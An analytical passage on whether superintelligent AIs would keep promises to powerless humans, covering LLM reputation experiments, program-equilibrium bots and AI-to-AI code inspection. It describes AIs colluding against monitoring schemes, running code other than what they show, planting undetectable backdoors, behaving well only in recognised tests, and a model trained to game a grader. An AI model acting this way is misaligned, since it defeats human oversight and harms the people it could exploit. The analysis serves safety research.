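Tewolde and colleagues also tried showing each model whom its partner had played against and how those players had behaved. The average score fell to 23, but results varied so much between games that the drop may mean little. With this information, an observer can excuse a betrayal because of who the victim was. Theories of indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others, include rules that count every refusal against the donor and rules that forgive a refusal to help someone disreputable. AIs could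 have a rule that forgives any treatment of humans. But in all these experiments the victims are the same kind of player as the observers, so the results can't show whether the models would use such a rule.

### The missing test

A search of recent papers turned up no experiment on whether an agent trusts a peer less after the peer has harmed a human or a weaker party. Two come fairly close. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), researchers programmed agents to withhold everything they had promised in round 10. Their partners, three humans in one version and language models in the other, kept trading with them afterwards. But the partners had been cheated directly, and the human version had only three participants.

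*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an agent judged a human. A researcher posing as the agent's owner told it that a man was trying to harm the owner, and asked it to warn everyone. The agent e-mailed its whole contact list. An agent can therefore spread word of misconduct quickly, but this one was following an instruction, and the accusation was false.

A direct test could use a trust game. An observer model receives 10 points and decides how many to entrust to another agent, which can return some or keep them all. Before deciding, some observers see that the agent broke a promise to a human who couldn't retaliate, some that it broke the same promise to an equal, and some nothing at all. Let A be the average amount entrusted with no record, H the amount after a breach against a human and P the amount after a breach against an equal. The useful figure is

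(A − H)/(A − P).

It is 0 if observers treat humans as Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer treats his hen, and 1 if they think a promise counts the same whoever received it. It would be one sixth with averages of 8, 7 and 2.

Three additions would make the result more useful. Developers train models to care about people, so the experimenters should repeat the test with the victim described only as a player who can't punish anyone, to separate a dislike of harm to humans from a judgement about reliability. They should tell some observers that the offender has since changed its name, weights or operator, or has grown much more capable, to find out which changes lead observers to disregard its record. They should also let the offenders keep playing, because observers may distrust agents that would have treated them honestly.

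Such a test would settle the point only for the models tested. Every model in these experiments dates from 2025 or earlier, and a superintelligence might not judge cruelty as they do. The experimenters also told most of these agents to maximise their own points and explained the rules, so the results show how models respond to incentives that have been explained to them.

The difference between chat and reasoning models may be more informative. Some of the chat models that Zhu and colleagues tested kept donating when they couldn't benefit from it, while the reasoning models donated mainly when they could. If greater ability generally makes agents follow incentives more closely, more of the strongest AIs would be selective keepers, and a peer would learn less from seeing one of them rob humans. This is a guess based on eight models, and in *CoopEval* newer models betrayed each other in single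 games whether or not they reasoned first.

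## Trust through inspection of code and values

Peers keep track of what an AI has done to predict what it will do next. If they could find that out by reading its code or values, they would learn little from a past robbery. They also wouldn't have to decide whether a copied or rewritten AI is still the one that committed the robbery, because they could inspect the current AI directly.

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out a version of this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), partly as an answer to Hobbes's Foole. He compared a straightforward maximizer, which cheats whenever it would gain by cheating, with a constrained maximizer, which keeps agreements with others it takes to be constrained maximizers and won't cooperate with the rest. Which does better depends on how well agents can judge each other's characters. The straightforward maximizer does better if agents are opaque, because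 nobody can tell the two types apart, but if agents are transparent, everyone knows its character for certain and it finds nobody to cheat. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their characters with less than certainty but better than by guessing.

He also calculated how much better than guessing they must do. Suppose that two agents get 2 each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if they don't cooperate, and that a cheat gets 3 from a partner who keeps the agreement and ends up with 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and p the probability that two of them recognise each other. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximizer takes a cheat for one of its own kind while the cheat reads it correctly. The constrained maximizer then averages 1 + rp − (1 − r)q and the straightforward one 1 + 2rq, so constraint pays if

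p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If every agent reads every other correctly with the same probability a, and agents' errors are independent, then p is a², q is a(1 − a), and the left side becomes a/(1 − a). Agents then have to read each other correctly more than 75% of the time when half the population is constrained, and about 92% of the time when only a tenth is.

This calculation assumes that everyone reads everyone else equally well. A superintelligence could be translucent to its peers and opaque to the humans who made it. Gauthier's reason for dealing honestly would then apply to its peers but not to the humans.

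### Programs that read each other

In mutual inspection, two AIs examine each other's code, weights or values to predict how the other will act. Game theorists study an idealised form of it in which two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each submits a program that can read the other's code and then chooses that player's move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

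In the simplest cooperative example, which predates the term, a program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program will meet defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the two cooperate even though they play only once.

Such a program cooperates with hardly any others, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself because the copy has a different comment, a note in the code that has no effect on what the program does. Two AIs from different developers would never match. The programs can't solve this by running each other to see what the other does, because each would have to run the other running it, and neither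 would ever finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

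It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". The definition of FairBot gives

□B → A and □A → B.

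A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it follows that

□(A and B) → (A and B).

In words, if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever a system like Peano Arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "if there is a proof of S, then S", it can also prove S. This is surprising because the statement looks harmless, yet the system can prove it only for an S that it can prove anyway. Here S is "A and B", so a proof that both FairBots cooperate exists. Each finds it and cooperates.

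The argument relies only on FairBot's rule, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but the 2016 work on bounded agents extends Löb's theorem to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also studied FairBot's mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these defect against each other, by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate. When the mirror image meets a FairBot, it cooperates and the FairBot defects. This last result was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved it for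 their formal system. The program that cooperates by default therefore does worse than the one that requires proof of cooperation, both when the two meet and when each plays its own copy. A laboratory that released any AI it couldn't prove dishonest would be following the mirror image's rule.

Running the other program can also work if each program sometimes skips that step. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that a program can cooperate with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise run its opponent and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of programs running each other ends after about 100 steps on average, when one cooperates without running its opponent. Each program back up the chain then copies that cooperation. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 1% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

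### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, a program that cooperates with every opponent. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault, because FairBot could have defected and received a payoff of 3 instead of 2. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The unconditional cooperator cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

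To check that requirement, PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms, which add the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. A FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that any statement has no proof would also show that the system is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. With the added assumption, PrudentBot recognises FairBots and other PrudentBots as worth cooperating with. The table gives the score of the program in each row.

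| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot here, and it does better against the unconditional cooperator because it defects. It cooperates selectively, and its peers can read its code. FairBot and PrudentBot still cooperate with it when it exploits the unconditional cooperator, since they check only how it will treat them and DefectBot.

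Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with FairBot while defecting against the unconditional cooperator unless it examined how its opponent treats a third program. Any program that decides only by what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour toward itself will cooperate with the unconditional cooperator if it cooperates with FairBot, because both provably cooperate with it. PrudentBot can tell them apart only by how they treat DefectBot. Third parties therefore matter even between programs that read each other's code perfectly, and a different program could use the same kind of check to punish those who exploit the weak.

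Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting an unconditional cooperator by comparing it to a cold virus. A person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that cooperates, but nobody thinks he should repay it by infecting his friends. In a footnote, they added that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, and that this applies far more to human beings than to viruses.

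Humans who have given up their off switch are somewhere between the two cases. They can make predictions and would make their cooperation conditional, but they have already cooperated. Their remaining options depend on how well they could inspect the AI's code and values before they let it grow.

### A third AI that both sides trust

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe searching for proofs in Peano Arithmetic as a stand-in for the more general reasoning superintelligences would use to trust each other, partly because a proof about a program is certain only in a mathematical world. They also suggest a practical method that doesn't require either AI to understand the other completely. Two superintelligences could together supervise the building of a third that both trust, then hand power over to it in small portions until it was strong enough to carry out the deal itself.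 Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, though rulers can't design the child.

The advantage of a new AI is that it can be simpler than the old ones, each of which has its own history of training and self-modification that another AI might never untangle. The two old AIs can choose a legible design for it together. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AIs could also redesign themselves to be legible, if that took fewer resources than building something new.

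Handing power over in portions protects each side if the other stops contributing halfway. If each has pledged half its resources in 100 equal portions and they take turns, neither is ever more than 0.5% of its resources ahead of the other. But this doesn't help if one of them has corrupted the third AI, which could behave perfectly through all 100 portions and then serve the side that corrupted it.

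Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans could not take part in arrangements like these, because they could neither propose a trustworthy mind design nor tell an honest proposal from a swindle. An AI might offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have to take its word that the tools work. It might offer to help build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to build robust ones could also build ones that are easy to bypass.

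Humans couldn't rely on an AI's record of honest deals with other AIs either. In Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, a used-car salesman asks $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay if he is at least 80% sure that the car works. He may have read that nine in ten used-car deals are honest, but he can't apply that rate to his own deal if the honest deals were all with mechanics.

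If an AI keeps its deals only with those who can tell which AIs will keep them, humans are excluded because they lack that skill, though in principle they could acquire it. If they could inspect a young AI, predict what it would later do, and release only one that would keep its word, even an AI without honour would have to become one that keeps its word to be released. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is technically possible, but say that humanity is nowhere near understanding AIs well enough.

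### What inspection can miss

It is also uncertain whether superintelligences could establish trust by inspecting each other's code and values. Assadi objects that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. He isn't sure that sharing weights would give AIs any advantage over people, who can also scan each other's brains but would not learn much from the scans about whether to sign a contract.

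Researchers have made some progress in reading neural networks. In a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: giving answers that an automated grader would rate highly, even when they were worse for the user. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. But the model was not very good at hiding its objective, and the successful teams had the data that had shaped it. In the same year Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the steps by which a model arrived at particular answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind,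 argued in 2025 that such methods will not reliably find a deceptive AI, though they are useful alongside other checks.

A superintelligence would read networks far better than these teams, but it would be inspecting another superintelligence, which may have had years to prepare. If the ability to read networks and the ability to hide things in them improve at the same pace, superintelligences of similar ability could remain only partly readable to each other, however capable they become.

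Some hidden behavior in a model may escape any feasible inspection. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues gave examples in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in a way its owner doesn't expect. In one construction, the trigger requires a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an inspector who merely queries the model has practically no chance of setting it off. Another construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the model's architecture, weights and training data. The saboteur follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

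These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve with a realistic amount of computing. An inspector with unlimited computing could find the backdoor. A superintelligence wouldn't have unlimited computing, but it might discover that one of the assumptions is false, since nobody has proved them. The construction that hides a backdoor from full inspection also applies only to particular training methods, which are much simpler than the ones behind today's language models.

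Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that one common kind of backdoor can't have this protection, the kind where the saboteur only supplies training examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. If those examples are enough to teach the model the trigger, an inspector who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger was easy to learn, the saboteur's success and the inspector's rose together, and when it was hard, both did no better than chance.

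The result has two limits that matter for superintelligences. The inspector needs examples of the trigger, and a saboteur can make the trigger almost never occur. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover a saboteur who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly. An AI that has rewritten itself controls both, so its peers can't rely on the result when they inspect it.

Two AIs that build a third together are in a better position. They could draw the random numbers jointly, so that neither controls them, and each could repeat the training run to check that it produces the same weights. Either could still hide something in the design or the training data. Assadi expects such sabotage to be a real obstacle to what he calls treaty bots, AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He adds that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design at all.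 A weak AI working with a strong one would therefore have to trust the strong one's engineering, which leaves it nearly as badly off as the humans.

### The code on show and the code that runs

Barasz and colleagues admit that the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" in their game is artificial. A superintelligence could show its peers an honest program and run a different one, and even a perfect reader would learn only about the program it was shown. To rule this out, the peers would need access to the hardware and would need to know that the superintelligence isn't also running another program elsewhere.

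Duclaux and colleagues define a player as having undetectable deviations if, whatever program it might submit, it can substitute another that takes any action it likes and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes of the program game are exactly those of the ordinary game, as long as each player settles on one program and doesn't pick at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect. The code FairBot reads would have no connection to how its opponent behaves. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing has the same weakness, because an opponent that can tell a test from the actual game can behave well in every test and still cheat.

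That result applies to a single game. If the players will meet again, either can punish a fraud it discovers later, so reputation partly replaces inspection. A superintelligence that showed false code to one peer would have a record of doing so, which every other peer would have good reason to care about.

Honest disclosure can also harm an AI, because letting a peer inspect its code and values reveals where its defences are weak and the worst terms it would accept in a negotiation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a setting, from a 2023 paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, in which players can choose whether to disclose their private information. A program in that setting can make its disclosure depend on the other program's predicted response. It runs the other program to check whether that program sticks to the agreed behaviour. If not, it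 holds the other player to the worst result it can force.

This still requires each program to be open to the others. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their commitments or their models' source code may be impractical. Cryptographers can prove that a program has some property without revealing the program, which might help, but someone would first have to define "trustworthy" as a property that a proof could establish. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no theorem that anyone could prove about an AI in an unpredictable world and that would also mean the AI is good for everyone. Two superintelligences could settle for a narrower guarantee, such as that neither will attack the other for a thousand years, but an attack is also hard to define.

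### Language models in the program game

Current models can already play a crude version of the program game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

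Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs. The agents played ten rounds, and before each new round they could see the opponent's last program and how the games had gone. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote programs that seemed meant mainly to mislead a reader, and they didn't do much better than the others. While playing, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. This use then dropped sharply, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner concluded that agents had moved toward responding to the opponent's past behaviour. So agents found past behaviour useful even with free and perfect access to code, perhaps because behaviour is simpler to work with. The programs were short and legible, but the networks that wrote them remained opaque.

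Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency. They took eight simple programs, gave each a hint about which of the eight it was facing, and varied how much the hint revealed. A program cooperated if it put enough probability on opponents that it would cooperate with, and the researchers also varied the required probability. Cooperation appeared abruptly as the hints revealed more. When programs required a probability of 80%, every stable outcome was mutual defection when the hint removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50%, the threshold was 14% with the same kind of hint. When they required certainty, only complete transparency was enough.

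The thresholds depend on the eight programs, but superintelligences' need for reputation could end just as abruptly, even if their ability to read each other improved slowly. Any protection that humans got from that need would end too. Duclaux and colleagues worry about a related danger, that some plans for controlling AIs rely on AIs checking each other's work and would fail if the AIs colluded. Mutual cooperation stands for this collusion in their model, so they recommend paying attention to how much AIs can learn about one another.

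AIs may also trust each other on very little evidence. In the experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, six of nine models defected in a single Prisoner's Dilemma at a similarity score of 0% and cooperated every time at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80% and in none at the highest scores. Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently found it highly similar to their own. A breaker that could write reasoning in the right style would pass an inspection like that.

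### When conduct still matters

Assadi argues that property rights will keep constraining AIs as long as they have to predict each other's behaviour from the past. How long that lasts depends on how accurate inspection becomes. Suppose a peer gives an AI even odds of being trustworthy, and a breach of a promise to humans halves the odds, as it does when universal and selective keepers are equally common. If an inspection that is right 99% of the time finds the AI trustworthy, the odds rise to 99 to 1 and trust is 0.99. A breach lowers the odds to 49.5 to 1, and trust falls only to 0.98. If the inspection is right 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2 and trust is 0.60. A breach lowers the odds to 3 to 4, and trust falls to 0.43.

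| Inspection is right | Trust without a breach | Trust after a breach | Loss if full trust is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 17.1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.1 |

The last column is the most that a superintelligence would give up to keep its promise if its peers were sure to hear of a breach. Poor inspection hardly changes the figure, and even at 90% it is about half its value without inspection. At 99%, the superintelligence would still keep a promise if that meant giving up less than about 1. That might be enough to make it give up a planet, but not a galaxy. So humans who rely on its reputation are better off if AIs are bad at inspecting each other.

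Losing one point of trust can also matter more than it appears to in the table. Suppose a peer gains 1 from a joint project if its partner is honest and loses 66 if the partner cheats. At a trust of 0.99, the peer gains 0.33 on average. After the breach, the chance that its partner will cheat has nearly doubled, so the peer would lose 0.33 on average and would refuse. Superintelligences might have many projects like this, in which a partner's betrayal would be fatal. They would also have the most reason to inspect each other again before starting one.

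Repeated inspection helps only if the mistakes are independent. If ten independent inspections, each right 60% of the time, all find the AI trustworthy, trust rises from 0.50 to 0.98. But a backdoor that fools one inspection will probably fool the other nine, and then trust should stay near 0.60. A promise to humans is a different kind of test, so it may add evidence that a tenth inspection wouldn't.

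The figures in the table also assume independence: among trustworthy AIs, those that have robbed humans are as likely to pass inspection as those that haven't, and the same is true among untrustworthy ones. This will often be false. If an inspection shows in detail that an AI keeps its word to anyone who can check up on it and to nobody else, its peers already expect it to rob humans, so learning that it has done so shouldn't reduce their trust at all.

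An inspection can also err in the other direction. Suppose it finds that an AI keeps its promises to everyone, and the AI then robs its humans. The inspection was wrong, and the AI's peers have to ask what kind of AI would want to fool it. A selective keeper, which keeps its promises to other AIs but not to humans, has little reason to, because its peers would have dealt with it anyway. A breaker, which would also break its promises to other AIs, has to hide what it is. The peers should therefore lose far more trust than the table suggests, and they should also doubt their inspections of other AIs. A selective keeper that means to rob its humans would do best to let its peers see that intention beforehand.

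## Whether AIs that read each other's code would still care how humans are treated

FairBot and other PrudentBots cooperate with PrudentBot even though its code shows that it exploits unconditional cooperators. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of superintelligences that can inspect each other, in which case an AI's past treatment of humans would tell the others little.

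Even if AIs that can read each other's code stopped caring about past conduct as evidence, they might still care how humans are treated. An AI's code also reveals its disposition toward humans, meaning what it would do to them given the chance, even if the chance never comes. A peer could refuse to deal with an AI because of that disposition, while knowing for certain that the AI would treat the peer itself honestly. Whether it refused would depend on the rules it follows, not on what it knows.

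### A program that protects unconditional cooperators

Programs could follow such a rule, because a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. Barasz and colleagues give two odd examples. JustBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with FairBot, and TrollBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

The published example closest to a rule protecting humans is a sample entry in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, which announced a 2013 contest on the forum LessWrong. The entry runs its opponent against one particular program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with that program. But it never checks how the opponent will treat the entry itself, so an opponent could cooperate with that one program, defect against everything else and score 3 against the sample entry every time.

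Adding FairBot's condition closes this gap. Let Protector be a program that cooperates with X only if it can prove two things: that X cooperates with Protector, and that X cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. Protector is this reference's own construction, and no published program seems to combine the two conditions. Its results against the other programs follow from the methods of Barasz and colleagues:

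- **The unconditional cooperator.** It cooperates with everybody, including Protector and copies of itself, and this is easy to prove. Protector therefore cooperates with it.
- **Another Protector.** Each can prove that the other spares the unconditional cooperator, by the step above. Each then cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, which is FairBot's rule, so Löb's theorem leads them to cooperate as it does two FairBots.
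- **FairBot.** It provably cooperates with the unconditional cooperator too, so the same reasoning applies and the two cooperate.
- **PrudentBot.** It defects against the unconditional cooperator. If the axioms prove only true statements, there is no proof that it cooperates, so Protector defects. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it, so it defects as well.

PrudentBot would have cooperated with Protector if Protector had cooperated with it. Protector accepts a score of 1 instead of 2 because of how PrudentBot treats someone else.

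### Two conventions

Suppose each AI plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each of N peers and once with the humans, whom the unconditional cooperator represents. The payoffs are the same 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. A share p of the peers are Protectors and the rest are PrudentBots. A Protector scores 2 with each Protector, 1 with each PrudentBot and 2 with the humans, which makes

2pN + (1 − p)N + 2 = N(1 + p) + 2.

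A PrudentBot scores 1 with each Protector, 2 with each PrudentBot and 3 with the humans, or N(2 − p) + 3. Being a Protector pays more if

p > 1/2 + 1/(2N).

For ten peers the threshold is 0.55.

| Protectors among ten peers | Protector's score | PrudentBot's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | 18 | 17 |
| 10 | 22 | 13 |

Either convention can therefore sustain itself. An AI's payoff drops from 22 to 13 if it starts robbing humans when everybody else is a Protector, and from 23 to 12 if it starts protecting humans when everybody else is a PrudentBot. The AIs could be equally selfish, powerful and good at reading code in both cases, and nothing in the game selects the convention that protects humans.

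The humans' share is small in this example. If h is what an AI gains by robbing the humans instead of cooperating with them, the threshold becomes 1/2 + h/(2N). When h reaches N, the threshold reaches 1 and the protective convention can't sustain itself. With ten peers, an AI benefits from robbing the humans, even if every peer objects, when h is more than ten times what it gains from one peer's cooperation.

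Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games in 2004, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates it. A set of payoffs can come from a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce them by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and every player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

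In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both players cooperate, and also one in which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates only half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. If humans count as a player, the theorem guarantees them only what they could secure with every superintelligence acting against them, which may be nothing. So it allows equilibria in which superintelligences treat humans generously and equilibria in which they take everything humans have.

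Tennenholtz proved the theorem with programs that compare source code, which are brittle. Programs that run each other are sturdier, but they have trouble with third parties. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* illustrates this with three players, who get 6 each if all cooperate. If player 2 defects, it gets 11. Player 1 can take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3 without losing anything. That leaves player 2 with 8, still more than it gets by cooperating, so player 3 must defect too to deter it, which brings player 2 down to 5.

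A program that runs player 2 and sees it defect can't tell whether player 2 defected without provocation or was punishing player 3. Programs that share a source of random numbers can avoid this problem. Protector avoids it more simply, because an unconditional cooperator never defects, so no program that defects against it can be retaliating. But real humans could well have provoked retaliation, and an AI that robbed them could claim that they had.

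### Who would do the refusing

An AI that refuses to deal with a robber loses the robber's cooperation, so each AI would prefer that others did the refusing. FairBot shows how cheaply an AI can leave it to them. It spares unconditional cooperators, so Protectors cooperate with it, but it also cooperates with PrudentBots. Suppose an AI's ten peers are three Protectors, three FairBots and four PrudentBots. Then the AI would score

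- 18 as a Protector,
- 20 as a PrudentBot,
- 22 as a FairBot.

FairBot does better than Protector in any population that contains PrudentBots. It benefits when robbery is unprofitable, without giving up anything to make it so.

With the same figures, an AI that changes from FairBot to PrudentBot gains 1 from the humans and loses 1 with each Protector among its peers. Two Protectors are enough to make the change a net loss, or more than h of them if the humans' share is a larger number h. A few Protectors could therefore keep the other AIs honest toward humans, as long as those AIs respond to incentives.

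Some AIs would still have to go first. If eleven AIs are all PrudentBots, each scores 23. If three become Protectors, those three fall to 14, while each of the other eight scores 20 and could score 22 by becoming a FairBot. Once all eight have switched, every AI scores 22, the humans are safe, and no AI gains by changing its program alone. But the three that went first have dropped from 23 to 22 even though they succeeded completely, so no selfish AI would volunteer.

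Once the robbers are gone, a Protector loses nothing by refusing to deal with them. Everyone can read its threat in its code in advance, and the Protector loses by making the threat only when somebody ignores it. The objection about these losses is therefore much stronger against starting the convention than against keeping it.

Protectors and FairBots now score the same, so nothing stops FairBots from gradually replacing Protectors. When the last Protector is gone, programs can again benefit from robbing humans. Duclaux and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of eight programs, where the higher-scoring ones became more common. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, but the starting mix determined which programs survived. In most populations, their version of FairBot coexisted with unconditional cooperators, which scored just as high. If the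 unconditional cooperators had taken over completely, DefectBot could have invaded.

All the programs that survived in those simulations also cooperate with unconditional cooperators. This offers humans only limited reassurance, because the eight programs simulated did not include PrudentBot. It would probably have done well, since it can exploit unconditional cooperators and still cooperate with FairBot.

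A stricter rule, under which AIs refuse to deal with anyone who deals with robbers, could remove FairBot's advantage. But it would also exclude the humans, because an unconditional cooperator deals with everybody, including robbers. The rule would need an exemption for those who can't refuse. Even then, an AI following it would do better than a FairBot only if more than half its peers were equally strict.

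### What could tip the choice

The only advantage of the convention that robs humans is that every AI in it scores 23 instead of 22. The difference is small only because the humans in this example own little.

AIs that coordinate well could stop protecting the weak together. If five of eleven Protectors became PrudentBots at once, their payoffs would drop from 22 to 17. The remaining six would each have five Protectors among their ten peers, which is below the threshold, so they would switch too, and everybody would reach 23. If all eleven switched at once, nobody would lose anything, even briefly. Selfish AIs have no such reason to switch back together. Humans would therefore have to hope either that AIs can't coordinate the switch or that something makes them want to keep protecting the weak.

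An AI that isn't sure it will stay strong has such a reason. Suppose it has some chance z of ending up as powerless as the humans, facing ten stronger AIs. It would then score 2 with each of them if they were Protectors and 0 if they were PrudentBots. It prefers the protective convention if

20z > 1 − z,

which holds once z exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. An AI that expects a better model to replace it could easily put its chances higher than that. But this is a reason to protect powerless AIs, and humans benefit only if the rule makes no distinction between the two. An AI could instead write a program that tests how others treat obsolete AIs and ignores how they treat humans.

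Some AIs might care about humans. Barasz and colleagues note that a person who cared about a cold virus as much as about his friends would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Similarly, an AI that valued humans' welfare enough would rather cooperate with them than rob them. That alone makes it behave like FairBot, which spares humans but keeps dealing with AIs that rob them. To become a Protector, it must also mind what other AIs do to humans and expect that refusing to deal with the robbers would make a difference. In the example with eleven AIs, three with that attitude would be enough, provided they would accept a score of 14 until the others changed.

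Habits formed while humans still had power could also determine the starting mix. This is of limited help, because humans who can retaliate are not unconditional cooperators, and PrudentBot deals honestly with anyone whose cooperation provably depends on its own. A Protector and a PrudentBot would therefore have the same long record of fair dealing from that period. They differ in their code, which other AIs could read but humans perhaps could not.

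AIs would have to make a habit of refusing to deal with other AIs that would cheat the powerless. Humans could try to require this while they still had authority. At that stage, AIs might lose little by refusing, if few others were openly willing to cheat. It is unclear whether the habit would survive into superintelligence.

Little is known about when conventions of this kind spread through a population. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. This version cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify and with programs that reward such cooperation in others. The paper leaves open under what conditions a population containing it would evolve until every member gave the same rewards. The question is probably harder to answer for Protector, which rewards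 good treatment of a third party that can give nothing in return.

Critch and colleagues also suggest how two institutions might begin to cooperate without a contract. Each adopts policies that make it cooperate once it knows that the other will. After inspecting each other, they sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction comes true because both can read it. AIs willing to protect humans if enough others did could start cooperating this way, and so could AIs willing to rob humans.

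### Whether the check would be about humans

Protector checks how another AI treats a program that always cooperates, which is only a stand-in for humans. A superintelligence whose code can tell humans from such programs could cooperate with all of the programs and still rob humans. The sample entry in the 2013 contest has an extreme form of this weakness, because it checks the treatment of a single program, which an opponent could recognise by its text.

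Testing has a related limit, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well in it. Other AIs could stage many encounters between an AI and people who can't retaliate, but they could hardly recreate the situation that matters, in which the AI really controls everything the humans own and knows it.

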